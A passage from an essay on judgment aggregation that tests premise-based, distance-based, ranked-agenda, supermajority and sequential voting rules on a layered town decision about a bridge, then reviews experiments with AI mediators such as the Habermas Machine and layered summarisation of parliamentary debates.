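Another objection to a conclusion that everyone rejects is that nobody can defend it, because nobody believes all the reasons for it. At a public meeting about the bridge, each of the nine residents could argue for two of the conditions but would have to argue against the third.

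Pettit replies that members can also endorse a decision without voting for it, by having the power to contest it or leave the group and choosing not to use that power. No group can vote on all its procedures, because it would first have to vote on how to hold each vote, so its members must accept some procedures in this other way. This form of procedural acceptance may be enough for a decision to take effect, but it is weak evidence that members endorse the decision in any other sense, especially in a town, where leaving means moving house. In a layered process, residents may also fail to object because they wrongly believe that their neighbours support the result.

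Kornhauser and Sager (2004) object to treating a group like a person. An ideally consistent person can bring her reasons and conclusions into line. When a group's opinions are divided in a paradoxical way, it can form an orderly view by voting on either the reasons or the outcomes, but not both. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that if integrity requires both, perfect integrity is impossible for groups.

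A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about Pettit's work, makes a related objection that no single majority accepted one premise and then another, because each vote has a different majority. On this view, someone who says "the majority accepts *Trade*, *River* and *Afford*, so it should accept *Build*" is treating three overlapping majorities as if they were one person.

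That describes the residents correctly, but it doesn't settle what they should do. A court or council has to issue one decision on behalf of people who disagree, and it can be responsible for that decision even if no individual would have made it alone. Whether the group should set aside a unanimous conclusion depends partly on whom the decision is for.

### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

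Nehring illustrates this with two people who are considering an investment and would share the profits equally. It pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor gives the first event a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance. The other believes the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and would refuse. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both and a 25% chance of success, which implies that the pair should invest.

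Nehring calls this a case of shared self-interest and argues that the pair should refuse, because both still expect to lose money even though they know each other's estimates. Telling them to rely on the 25% figure would override their judgment for their own good. Nehring objects that rational people can disagree because they start from different assumptions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either of them has made a mistake. Nehring also argues that even if one of them has, people have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

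Reasons could still matter to a self-interested group whose members want different outcomes, since a minority's proposal might deserve to win because it has stronger reasons behind it. But Nehring sees no point in overruling a unanimous group to make its decision more legitimate, because the group would have nobody to justify itself to.

Suppose that the two people are trustees and the money belongs to a child. Nehring calls this shared responsibility. The trustees' preferences no longer matter in themselves, and their estimates are only information to use on the child's behalf. If the two events are independent, the estimates for each event contain all the relevant information. The trustees' agreement on 9% adds nothing further, so the pair may be right to invest.

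To apply the same reasoning to the bridge, suppose each condition still gets six votes from the nine residents, but the same six people accept all three conditions and the other three accept none. Six of the nine now want the bridge. If the three conditions are separate factual questions and the residents are equally reliable, the evidence about trade, the river and the budget is the same as before. The earlier unanimous opposition came from how the opinions happened to be distributed among the residents, which has no bearing on whether the river is safe.

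Nehring admits the odd consequence that a sole trustee would be right to follow her own estimate and refuse, while two trustees who both agree with her would be right to invest. Nehring holds that a group that takes on a responsibility has its own viewpoint, distinct from its members' viewpoints. The example is less persuasive than the general point, because it depends on how the trustees combine their estimates. If they use the geometric mean (the square root of the product) instead of the ordinary average, each event has a 30% chance, success has a 9% chance, and they refuse. Nehring shows that no method that treats people equally and handles each event separately avoids such conflicts for every kind of decision. Still, trustees should have a better reason than the choice of average for investing a child's money against everyone's advice.

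### How strong the evidence has to be

For factual questions, it helps to ask how likely the derived conclusion is to be true. The same commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* complains that in a premise-based vote, the group rounds each result to true or false and then reasons from "fictitious values". It treats a condition that passes by one vote as fully established when it combines the conditions.

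That doubt can be large. Suppose that each condition was as likely to be true as false before the vote, and that residents judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. A six-to-three vote for a condition makes it about 93% likely to be true, and three such votes make all three conditions together about 80% likely. The town would then have good evidence for a conclusion that all nine residents rejected. If residents are right only 60% of the time, the three conditions together are only 46% likely to hold, which is slightly against the bridge.

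Suppose the judges on each panel are right 80% of the time. If each of three points passes by two votes to one, there is a 51% chance that all three are true, which is barely enough for damages in a civil case. If three grounds for a retrial each fail by two votes to one, there is a 49% chance that at least one is valid, so a court that refuses the retrial has nearly an even chance of denying it to someone entitled to one. Both courts should consider the size of their majorities. The judges' unanimous disagreement with the outcome is a useful warning that those majorities may be too small to support it.

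Nehring assumes that the members already know each other's judgments and have nothing left to learn, so his own argument doesn't use calculations like these. In practice, people often have more to learn. If two engineers inspect opposite banks of the river, both may oppose the bridge because neither knows about the other bank. Once they compare notes, they may both support it. Before a town overrules a unanimous conclusion, it should show residents the votes on each condition and ask them again. Those who trust their neighbours' judgment may change their minds. If nobody does, the town has less reason to think that the residents were merely missing information.

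The argument from responsibility is much weaker for the layered vote in which five of nine residents rejected every condition. If each resident is right 70% of the time, each condition is 30% likely to be true, and all three together are less than 3% likely. If the residents were more reliable, the bridge would be an even worse idea. The town's conclusion follows from its official premises, but those premises passed only because of how residents were seated, and most of the evidence was against them. Pettit's argument doesn't support the conclusion either, because it concerns groups that settle their premises by a majority of their members.

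Most public decisions involve both self-interest and responsibility, a mixture that Nehring leaves for later work. Residents would pay for the bridge and use it, but they would also be deciding for people downstream and for children who can't vote. If all of them still oppose it after seeing each other's reasons, the town should not build it, since they would have to pay for it and nobody else has a claim to one. The town could stay consistent by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each condition, which six out of nine don't reach. But when two of the three tables officially support the bridge, the town won't know that the residents unanimously oppose it unless somebody asks them.

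## Rules that keep a group consistent, applied layer by layer

A group that wants consistent judgments has to give up one of List and Pettit's conditions, and the available rules differ in which one they violate. The nine residents who ended up with a bridge none of them wanted can be used to test how each rule works when applied in layers. At each of tables 1 and 2, one resident accepts only *Trade* and *River*, one only *River* and *Afford*, and one only *Trade* and *Afford*. The three residents at table 3 reject all three claims. Everybody agrees that the town should build if, and only if, all three hold, so nobody accepts *Build*.

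A single majority vote of all nine would reject everything, which is consistent, so in this case the layers cause all the trouble.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure gives up independence only for the conclusion, *Build*, which the group derives from its votes on the premises. The result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent of each other, as *Trade*, *River* and *Afford* are. Applied layer by layer, the procedure leads to a decision to build the bridge.

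The result can also depend on which propositions the organisers call premises. For the three economists whose median forecasts didn't multiply correctly, Dietrich and List suggest multiplying the medians for output per worker and the number of workers, which gives a gross domestic product (GDP) of 2,756 billion euros. If the panel instead treated output per worker and GDP as the premises, it would forecast a GDP of 2,900 billion euros and 27.4 million workers, more than the median of 26 million. Both forecasts are consistent, and when variables all influence each other, as in an economy or a climate, there may be no good reason to call some of them basic.

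The conclusion-based procedure gives up completeness. Each table votes only on *Build* and rejects it by three votes to none, and the town rejects it by three tables to none. This is an ordinary layered vote on one proposition, so it can never approve a bridge that nobody wants, although 216 residents out of 1,000 can still get one approved. The town has no official view of trade, the river or the budget, so an opponent of the decision has no stated reasons to contest. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) thinks this may be good enough for a court but not for collective judgments in general.

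Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation*, report that premise-based voting is generally better at finding the truth than a majority vote on the conclusion. That depends on which mistake a town most wants to avoid. Suppose nine residents judge the three conditions independently and are each right about each condition 70% of the time:

| Chance that the town approves the bridge | Premise-based, all nine at once | Premise-based, three tables | Conclusion-based, all nine at once | Conclusion-based, three tables |
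|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three conditions hold** | 73% | 68% | 16% | 18% |
| **Exactly one condition fails** | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 1% |

A resident has to be right about three things to recognise a good bridge, and only 34% of residents will be right about all three. A vote on the conclusion therefore rejects most good bridges, but it hardly ever approves a bad one. If a bad bridge would ruin the river, the town might reasonably prefer to vote on the conclusion.

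### Choosing the closest consistent set

Another approach is to treat all the propositions alike. Under a distance-based rule, the group adopts the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest disagreements in total, across all members and propositions. The idea came from computer scientists merging databases that contradicted each other. When the judgments are rankings of options, this rule is the same as Kemeny's rule, a well-known voting method.

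At each of the two divided tables, the count goes like this:

| Judgment set the table could adopt | Disagreements on the conditions | Disagreements on *Build* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Accept two conditions, reject the rest | 4 | 0 | **4** |
| Accept one condition, reject the rest | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reject everything | 6 | 0 | 6 |

*Build* fails, but the three ways to accept two conditions tie, and each is the judgment set of one resident at the table. If tables 1 and 2 break the tie the same way, say by rejecting *Afford*, the town accepts *Trade* and *River*. If they break it differently, the town accepts only the one condition both tables accepted. The same rule applied to all nine residents at once would reject everything. Applying it in layers therefore still avoids the unwanted bridge, but the town officially accepts at least one condition that most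 residents reject.

Whoever writes the tie-breaking rule thus decides which reason the town gives for not building. Such ties are common, and *Iterative Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik and Jamroga, 2018) describes tie-breaking in this field as virtually unexplored. It also reports that, for many rules, it is computationally hard to tell whether a given judgment is among the winners. The bridge agenda has only eight consistent judgment sets, which anyone can check by hand, but an agenda with twenty independent conditions would have over a million.

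A variant of the rule minimises the number of disagreements for the unhappiest member instead of the total. It does badly at the divided tables, even though it sounds fairer. Accepting everything, rejecting everything and accepting any two conditions all leave the unhappiest resident with two disagreements, so a tie-break could again approve the bridge that nobody wants.

The ordinary version can't do that as long as the decision depends on a list of necessary conditions. If everybody rejects *Build*, accepting it adds one disagreement per member. The group can always have fewer disagreements in total by rejecting both *Build* and a condition that somebody doubts, because changing its answer on that condition adds fewer disagreements than the group has members.

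Other kinds of decision have no such protection. Suppose a town will build if at least one of three plans meets all four of its own requirements. Each of three residents thinks that a different plan meets all four and that the other two plans meet none of theirs, so all three want to build. Rejecting every requirement and the proposal to build produces 12 disagreements about requirements and three about building, or 15 in all. Accepting one complete plan and building produces 16. The closest consistent set therefore rejects building, even though all three residents want it.

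The "ranked agenda" rule avoids this. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) compares it with six others. The group goes through the possible judgments from the most widely supported to the least, and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Unanimous judgments come first and can't contradict each other, since every member holds all of them, so the group accepts them all. This also works in layers, because if every resident accepts a judgment, every table does too, and so does each layer above. The two divided tables would first reject *Build* and then accept two of the three conditions, with the same tie as before.

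### Asking for more than a majority

A group can keep voting on each proposition separately and stay consistent if it raises the threshold for acceptance and leaves some questions open. The necessary threshold depends on the agenda's largest minimally inconsistent set, meaning a contradictory set of propositions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. If that set contains *k* propositions, the group's judgments are always consistent when acceptance takes more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. Dietrich and List (2007) prove this in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*.

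On the bridge agenda, the largest minimal contradiction is *Trade*, *River*, *Afford* and "not *Build*", so *k* is 4 and a proposition needs the support of more than three quarters of the group to be accepted. The two-thirds threshold that protects a premise-based vote is lower because people don't vote on *Build* there. Exactly three quarters would not be enough, because if one of four residents accepts everything and the others each reject *Build* and a different one of the three conditions, all four propositions in the contradiction have three supporters.

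List proves it for a single group with the same counting argument that justified the two-thirds threshold. If a group accepted all *k* propositions in a contradiction, then for each one, fewer than 1/*k* of its members would not accept it. At least one member would therefore accept all *k*, which no consistent person can do.

The argument requires members to be consistent, but not to answer every question. It therefore also applies to a cluster of tables, even if some of the tables have no position on the river. If the residents are consistent, the judgments of their tables, the clusters and the town are consistent too, however many layers there are.

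At a table of three, a threshold of more than three quarters requires everyone to agree. All three tables reject *Build*, so the town does too. Tables 1 and 2 take no position on any of the conditions, so the town takes none either. The outcome looks the same as in the conclusion-based vote, but here the residents did vote on the reasons and didn't agree enough to meet the threshold.

In the thousand-person scheme, a table needs eight of its ten members to accept a proposition, a cluster needs eight of its ten tables, and the town needs eight of its ten clusters. Anything the town accepts therefore has at least 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 supporters, far more than the 216 that majority voting guarantees. But even with an 80% threshold at every layer, the guarantee is only 51% of the town, and a fourth layer would lower it to 41%.

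The guarantee is also weaker for several propositions together. Any two groups of eight at a table of ten share at least six people, so if the town accepts two propositions, at least 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents accept both. That minimum falls to 64 for three propositions and 8 for four. With five, there may be no resident who accepts them all. A long statement could therefore pass this test sentence by sentence, with a majority accepting each one, even if no resident accepts the whole statement.

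The price is silence. Three doubters at each of three tables in each of three clusters, 27 people in all, can keep the town from accepting something that the other 973 believe. In a single vote with the same rule it would take 250. Galam's method for random seating shows how often this would matter in a large population:

| Share of residents who accept a proposition | Chance that the town accepts it after three layers |
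|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

All three propositions would pass easily if everybody voted at once. The layered version effectively raises the threshold from 75% to about 85%.

The town also doesn't have to accept what follows from its own judgments. It can accept every condition and still leave *Build* open, as in the first bridge table under a two-thirds threshold, and it would have trouble explaining that to anyone. List says such a rule might suit groups with habits of consensus, such as the UN Security Council and the EU's Council of Ministers, but that they would risk stalemate.

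Cariani (2015), in *Local Supermajorities*, tries to reduce this loss with thresholds that adjust to the opinions members hold. If a majority of the group shares an entire judgment set, the group adopts it. This would help the first bridge table, where six of ten residents agreed about everything. When applied in layers, however, the rule again lets small minorities win, because 216 like-minded residents placed in the right groups could decide the town's whole position.

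### Taking the questions in order

Groups that meet regularly often settle one question at a time and treat their earlier decisions as fixed. In the formal version, called a sequential rule, the group puts the propositions in order and takes a majority vote on each, unless its earlier answers already settle it. This rule also gives up independence. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which the reasons come first in the order.

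For the nine residents, both the decision and the official reason for it depend on the order of the propositions. If the conditions come first, tables 1 and 2 accept all three and have to accept *Build*, so the town builds. If *Build* comes first, every table rejects it. Tables 1 and 2 then accept *Trade* and *River* by two votes to one, and have to reject *Afford*, although two of the three members at each table accept it. The town therefore rejects the bridge on the grounds that it can't afford it. If *Trade* had come last, the official reason would have been that the bridge wouldn't bring any trade.

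Grossi and Pigozzi retell an example with more at stake. Three presidents must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether acting is right if and only if the country has the weapons. The first president accepts all three. The second thinks the country has no weapons but that they should act anyway. The third thinks it has no weapons and that they should act only if it does. If they vote first on the weapons and then on the link between weapons and action, they conclude that the country has no weapons and that they shouldn't act. If they vote first on action and then on the link, they act, and are also committed to saying that the country has weapons, which two of the three don't believe.

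List points out that this dependence on order can be a virtue. A constitution should constrain ordinary laws, so it makes sense to settle constitutional questions first. But where no such priority exists, whoever sets the order has a great deal of power. The ranked agenda rule removes that power by letting the votes determine the order, except where there are ties.

In a layered process, the tables should at least all use the same order. Otherwise table 1 might reject *Afford* and table 2 might reject *Trade* only because they discussed the questions in a different order. The town would then accept only *River*, and the two tables would appear to have a disagreement about money and trade that doesn't exist among their members.

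### Giving different tables different questions

A long agenda is tiring, so a town may want to divide it up. Whether it can do this safely depends on how the questions are connected and who answers them.

Lang and colleagues study the first of these. They call two parts of an agenda independent if every consistent set of answers to one part is compatible with every consistent set of answers to the other. A rule is "agenda separable" if applying it to independent parts separately and combining the results always gives the same outcome as applying it to the whole agenda. In their example, online workers label photographs. Whether the first photo shows Paris depends on whether the Eiffel Tower is in it, not on whether the second shows Rome, so disagreement about one photo should not change the labels for the other.

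Some reasonable rules fail this test, even though it sounds too obvious to need a theorem. The ordinary distance-based rule and the ranked agenda rule pass, but the variant that protects the unhappiest member fails. When the committee of three considered only *Trade*, *River* and whether both were true, the three members' judgment sets tie under that variant. Suppose the committee also considers an unrelated question, whether to open the library on Sundays, which the first two members support and the third opposes. The committee then opens the library and, to compensate the third member, adopts that member's view of the bridge, even though nobody's opinion about the bridge has changed.

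Separability saves work because the group never has to search through combinations of unrelated answers. It also gives some protection against dishonest voting, since nobody can affect the decision on the bridge by lying about the library. The tie-breaking rule must be separable too, because a chair who prefers to say no to each project alone but yes to two together can still break separability.

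Parts of an agenda often overlap. One table might consider the river and another money, and the cost of protecting the river would belong to both. Lang and colleagues define a stricter test for such cases. A rule passes if the results still match when the two parts share propositions and the separate judgments agree on the shared ones. The ranked agenda rule passes this test too, but the distance-based rule fails.

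These results assume that the same people judge every part. If different tables judge different conditions, the town gives up anonymity, because an opinion about the river counts only if its holder sits at the right table. Suppose table 1 decides *Trade*, table 2 *River* and table 3 *Afford*. The first two accept their conditions by two votes to one and the third unanimously rejects its own, so the town doesn't build. The official reason will be whichever condition table 3 was assigned. The decision not to build is also only luck, because if table 3 were divided like the other two, the town would build the bridge against everyone's wishes. Nehring identified this risk in cases where specialists settle separate conditions.

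The town gains expertise. If three ecologists are each right about the river 90% of the time, a majority of them is right 97% of the time, while a majority of nine residents who are each right 60% of the time is right only 73% of the time. For a factual question like *River*, that difference could well justify the arrangement. It is harder to justify for *Afford*, which is partly about what residents are willing to pay. A town that divides its agenda could still let everyone vote on *Build*, so that it notices when the specialists' findings lead to a conclusion nobody shares.

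### When opinions line up

*A possibility theorem on aggregation over multiple interconnected propositions* (List 2003) introduced unidimensional alignment, a pattern under which plain majority voting gives consistent judgments. The members can be ordered in a single line so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are at one end and all the opponents are at the other. In an odd-sized group, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition.

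This result still holds with layers, as long as every group has an odd number of members. If the whole town can stand in such a line, so can the people at any one table, in the same order. The majority at that table agrees with its middle member on every proposition, so the table's official position is the complete judgment set of a real resident. The next layer combines the judgment sets of several of these residents, who are still in line, and returns the middle resident's set. The same happens in every layer above. The town's final position is therefore consistent, and at least one resident accepts all of it.

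That resident may not be the one in the middle of the whole town. Suppose nine residents are ranked from most to least optimistic about the bridge. Numbers 1 to 4 accept all three conditions and *Build*, numbers 5 and 6 accept only *Trade* and *River*, and numbers 7 to 9 reject everything. In a single vote, the town would agree with number 5 and not build. If the residents instead sit at three tables (1, 2 and 7; 3, 4 and 8; 5, 6 and 9), the middle members are numbers 2, 4 and 6. The town then agrees with number 4 and builds, although five of the nine are against it. With 729 residents in three layers of nine, the final position could be that of the 125th person from either end of the ranking, while the middle person is the 365th.

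The nine residents of the test case can't form such a line because, however the three at table 1 are ordered, the one in the middle rejects a condition that the other two accept.

A looser pattern also ensures consistency. In what Grossi and Pigozzi call a value-restricted group, every minimal contradiction contains two propositions that no member accepts together. In the earlier example, nobody in the town accepts *Trade* while rejecting *Build*, so no table can officially hold that combination. The tables therefore follow the same pattern as the residents, and so do the clusters. The town's position will be consistent, although it may not match any resident's.

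The majorities at a single table can contradict each other even when the town's overall majorities are consistent, as those of the nine residents are. An orderly pattern at each table doesn't guarantee consistency for the town either. Combining the positions of three tables can produce a contradiction even if everyone within each table agrees completely.

List thinks some societies may fit one of these patterns, especially where people divide along a familiar left-right line. Organisers can't know whether their town does until the ballots are in, so they would need another rule in reserve.

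### Voting against one's own view

So far, everyone has voted honestly. Under the premise-based procedure, though, any of the six residents at tables 1 and 2 could have stopped the bridge alone by lying. Someone who accepts *Trade* and *River* but opposes the bridge can pretend to reject *Trade*. The table then rejects *Trade* by two votes to one, the town rejects it by two tables to one, and *Build* fails. Here the lie gives everybody what they want, but a resident could use the same trick to block a bridge that most people support.

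List calls a rule manipulable if a member can ever make the group agree with them on some proposition by misreporting their own judgments. A rule for yes-or-no questions avoids this exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity. If only votes on *Build* affect the result on *Build*, and extra support never hurts, a person who opposes the bridge can do no better than vote against it. If judgments about *Trade* also affect *Build*, then in some cases a person can get the result they want on *Build* by lying about *Trade*.

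Dietrich and List's 2026 paper on collective intelligence extends this to numerical estimates. Their second theorem shows that if a rule accepts every combination of consistent estimates and can never be manipulated, it must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity (the result stays the same when a member switches to it). They had already shown that no rule can meet these two conditions and four others together when three or more questions constrain each other. This gives their third theorem, that no rule for such questions can simultaneously accept every combination of consistent judgments, always give a consistent result, treat members equally, be neutral between two competing camps, and be safe from manipulation.

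People can also manipulate distance-based rules by lying. Suppose three of seven residents accept *Trade*, *River* and *Build*, two accept only *Trade*, and two accept only *River*. The closest consistent set accepts all three, with eight disagreements, so the town builds the bridge even though four of the seven residents are opposed. If the two who accept only *Trade* pretended to reject it, *Trade* would lose by four votes to three, and the bridge would fail. If only one of them lied, the result would be a tie.

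Dietrich and List add that people may not use such opportunities, because they would need to know how others are going to vote and they might care about telling the truth. Deliberating in small groups makes it much easier to predict others' votes. A resident at a table of ten has just heard the other nine explain their views, so she can often be fairly sure how her table will vote, though she can't know what the other tables will do. She is also far more likely to cast the deciding vote at her table than in a town of 1,000.

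Organisers can manipulate a result even when everybody votes honestly. Grossi and Pigozzi give an example that could describe three residents who have no agreed conditions for building. One accepts *Trade* and *Build*, one accepts *Trade* but not *Build*, and one rejects both. If the organiser asks about *Trade* and *Build*, the majority accepts *Trade* and rejects *Build*. If the organiser instead asks about *Trade* and "if the bridge would bring trade, the town should build it", the third resident has to accept the second proposition under standard logic, because she thinks its "if" part is false. Both propositions then pass by two votes to one, and together they imply that the town should build. Independence limits this kind of manipulation, since the organiser had to take *Build* off the ballot to change the result.

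Each rule avoids contradictions at a different cost. For a decision like the bridge, the ranked agenda rule seems the best of them in layers, because it gives a complete answer and never overrules a unanimous town, although it has to break ties and people can exploit it. For a statement of what residents have in common, a supermajority is safer, since honest voting is always the best policy and open questions do less harm. The last two columns of the table apply when *Build* depends on a list of necessary conditions:

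| Rule | What it gives up | Layered result for the nine residents | Can the town build if no resident wants to? | Can false votes change the result on *Build*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Independence | Accepts everything and builds | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | Completeness | Doesn't build, gives no reasons | No | No |
| Distance-based | Independence | Doesn't build, accepts one or two conditions depending on ties | No | Yes |
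| Ranked agenda | Independence | Doesn't build, accepts one or two conditions depending on ties | No | Yes |
| Supermajority (more than three quarters) | Completeness | Doesn't build, leaves the conditions open | No | No |
| Sequential, conditions first | Independence | Accepts everything and builds | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential, *Build* first | Independence | Doesn't build, rejects the last condition in the order | No | No |
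| Different tables for different conditions | Anonymity and independence | Doesn't build, rejects the condition given to table 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Majority voting with aligned opinions | Freedom to hold any consistent views | Doesn't apply, because their opinions don't line up | No | No |

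## When groups write statements instead of casting votes

A town that uses one of these rules has to settle its list of propositions before anyone votes. With the Habermas Machine, residents instead write what they think in their own words, a language model drafts statements on their behalf, and the group judges whatever propositions the drafts contain. Voting theory then applies only to the choice between drafts.

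### From opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the machine from two copies of a language model called Chinchilla and trained each copy for a different job. For each question, the process had seven steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion and the reasons for it, in about 65 words on average.
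2. The first model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. The second model predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, going only by what that member wrote. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member.
4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates.
5. The members read the selected statements and rank them, and these real rankings decide the winner.
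6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The first model writes new candidates from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the system repeats steps 3 to 5.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question took about 15 minutes. The members never talked to each other, so they could learn what the others thought only from the drafts.

The elections use the Schulze method, which starts by comparing the drafts in pairs. If one draft beats each of the others, it wins. Otherwise the majorities may form a cycle like Condorcet's, and the method has to break it. Suppose nine residents rank drafts A, B and C. Four rank them A-B-C, three B-C-A, and two C-A-B. A beats B by six votes to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four.

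The method links these wins into chains and gives each chain the strength of its narrowest win. A has a chain to C through B, with wins of six and seven votes, so its strength is six. C's direct win over A has a strength of five, so A defeats C. A also defeats B, because A's direct win has a strength of six, while B's chain back to A through C has a strength of five. A therefore wins.

This method also works when some drafts are nearly identical, as some probably will be when a model writes 32 of them. Suppose six of ten residents want the bridge, and each resident can vote only for a favourite draft. Two similar drafts in favour might get three votes each and lose to a draft against the bridge with four. Under the Schulze method, each of the similar drafts beats the opposing draft by six votes to four.

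The researchers tested versions of the machine with parts missing and found that the simulated election contributed most to members' approval, which suggests that predicting which compromise people will like is more useful than writing compromises fluently.

### What the 2024 experiments found

More than 5,700 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of about five. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words, against 105), but members still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. This is a modest lead over trained amateurs,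 and it doesn't show how the machine would do against professional facilitators.

The critiques made more difference. In three sets of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine was given them for only some of the new statements, and the groups ranked those statements higher.

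The researchers also compared the wording of the statements with the members' opinions to estimate how much weight each side had. After the first round, majorities and minorities had weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques, minorities had more than their share. One likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about what is wrong with it.

These experiments measured approval, one of the five senses of endorsement, by asking members to read the finished text and say how strongly they agreed with it. Their choice between two statements is weaker evidence of approval. The experiments also changed what people thought. Groups were less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when participants only read each other's opinions. A table's statement may therefore describe views that its members formed partly by reading the drafts.

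### Whose ranking counts above the tables

At a table, the people who give the machine its inputs can also rank and criticise drafts. In the second layer, the inputs are ten statements, and the 2026 proposal for 1,000 residents doesn't specify who would rank the drafts. The procedure would work quite differently depending on who did.

The simplest approach is to treat each table's statement as if one person had written it. The second model would read the statement and predict how its imaginary author would rank the merged drafts. Any doubts that the statement left out would also be missing from the prediction. If the bridge table's statement favours building, the predicted ranking will too, and the four residents who oppose the bridge will have no influence on it.

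The system could instead keep the residents' original opinions and predict a ranking for each of the 100 people in the cluster. The two methods can select different drafts. Suppose a cluster must choose between a draft that favours building soon and one that favours waiting for a survey of the river. At each of six tables, six members prefer to build soon and four prefer to wait. At the other four tables, everyone prefers to wait. The draft for building soon wins six to four if each table counts as one participant, but the draft for waiting wins 64 to 36 if each resident does.

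Counting residents keeps seating from affecting the choice between drafts, but seating still affects the drafts themselves because the first model writes them from the table statements. The count also relies on opinions that may be out of date, since people's views change during the process, and on predictions that contain errors. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the second model may misinterpret people who don't express themselves in standard English, and that some of its errors could bias the results in ways that are hard to notice. At the tables, a real vote follows every simulated one and can correct such mistakes, but upper layers that used only predictions would lack that check.

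The town could also send a delegate from each table, or ask all the residents to rank the drafts at every layer. With the second option, each resident would have to read only about 1,000 words in all if each of the two upper layers offered four drafts of about 125 words. The hierarchy would then be used only for drafting, since residents would do the voting at every layer.

Ranking drafts would still not replace the critiques. In the 2024 experiments, minorities gained their extra weight only after people had objected to a draft. A model could write a critique for a table, but only from what the table's statement contains. If that statement omits one resident's worry about flooding, the critique won't point out that the cluster's statement omits it too.

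### Layered and one-pass texts compared

No published experiment seems to have asked people whether they endorse a text that has passed through several layers. The nearest test uses AI agents in place of people. Gudiño-Rosero built agents to represent 138 Swiss members of parliament from six parties, based on their votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023. For each of twelve proposals that later went to a popular vote, an AI mediator drafted a statement for each party. The party's agents rated how well the drafts represented them, and the mediator revised the statement over five rounds. A faction within the party counted as covered if its agents' average rating reached 3.75 out of 5.

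The main version used a single mediator for all of a party's agents. In the layered version, each faction's own mediator wrote one statement, and another mediator merged these into a statement for the party. The layered version covered more factions than the single mediator for the Greens and the Centre, and fewer for the other parties tested. A third version, with no mediator, did worse than the single mediator for all three parties on which Gudiño-Rosero tried it.

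The mixed result gives no reason to think that layers generally help or hurt coverage. It is also weak evidence about tables of residents with differing views, because the groups in the bottom layer consisted of like-minded politicians, who had few disagreements for a group statement to leave out. The agents also represented some parties' politicians better than others. Gudiño-Rosero had the agents rate the parties' official press releases, then compared the results with ratings based on what the same politicians had said about the proposals in parliament. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

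The single mediator's statements clearly covered more factions than the party's own press release in 47 of the 62 cases where a party had published one on the proposal. But press releases are meant to persuade voters and show unity, so they are an easy comparison for a statement meant to represent a party's internal differences.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides the best comparison of one-pass and layered summaries of real people's words. Five language models summarised 50 European Parliament debates, comprising 1,242 speeches, in several ways. In the one-pass version, the model read the whole debate and wrote the summary. In the version with the most layers, the model first summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then wrote one summary of all the issues, another of all the positions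 and so on, and finally merged these.

To measure whether a speaker had survived this process, another model tried to reconstruct the speaker's contribution from the final summary alone. The researchers scored how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech, with 1 as a perfect match. Most models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce this bias, but layers did. The regression results of Cunningham and colleagues imply these scores for two of the models:

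| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one pass | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, most layers | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one pass | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, most layers | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The layers made the treatment of speakers more equal, partly by representing the first speakers less well. GPT-5 had much less bias to correct. The two Claude models also represented English speakers more faithfully than people who spoke other languages, and layers mostly didn't help. Differences between political parties persisted too.

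The bottom layer in this experiment contained one speech at a time, so the model recorded each person's position before combining any of them, whereas a table of ten residents blends people's views in the first step. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that layers work only if they follow meaningful divisions in the material. They cite work by Ravaut and others in which layering improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of every other kind of text. Scientific papers have a standard structure, which a table of randomly chosen residents lacks.

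Repeated merging can also add material that nobody supplied. Ou and Lapata found in 2025 that it can amplify details a model has made up, according to *SPD-RAG* (2026), a paper about combining information from many documents. Their remedy is to give the model relevant passages from the original text instead of the intermediate summaries. In the town, the mediator for a cluster would then read some of the residents' own opinions instead of the table statements. This weakens the case for writing table statements as inputs, though residents could still use them to check the result.

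### What one round of summarising loses

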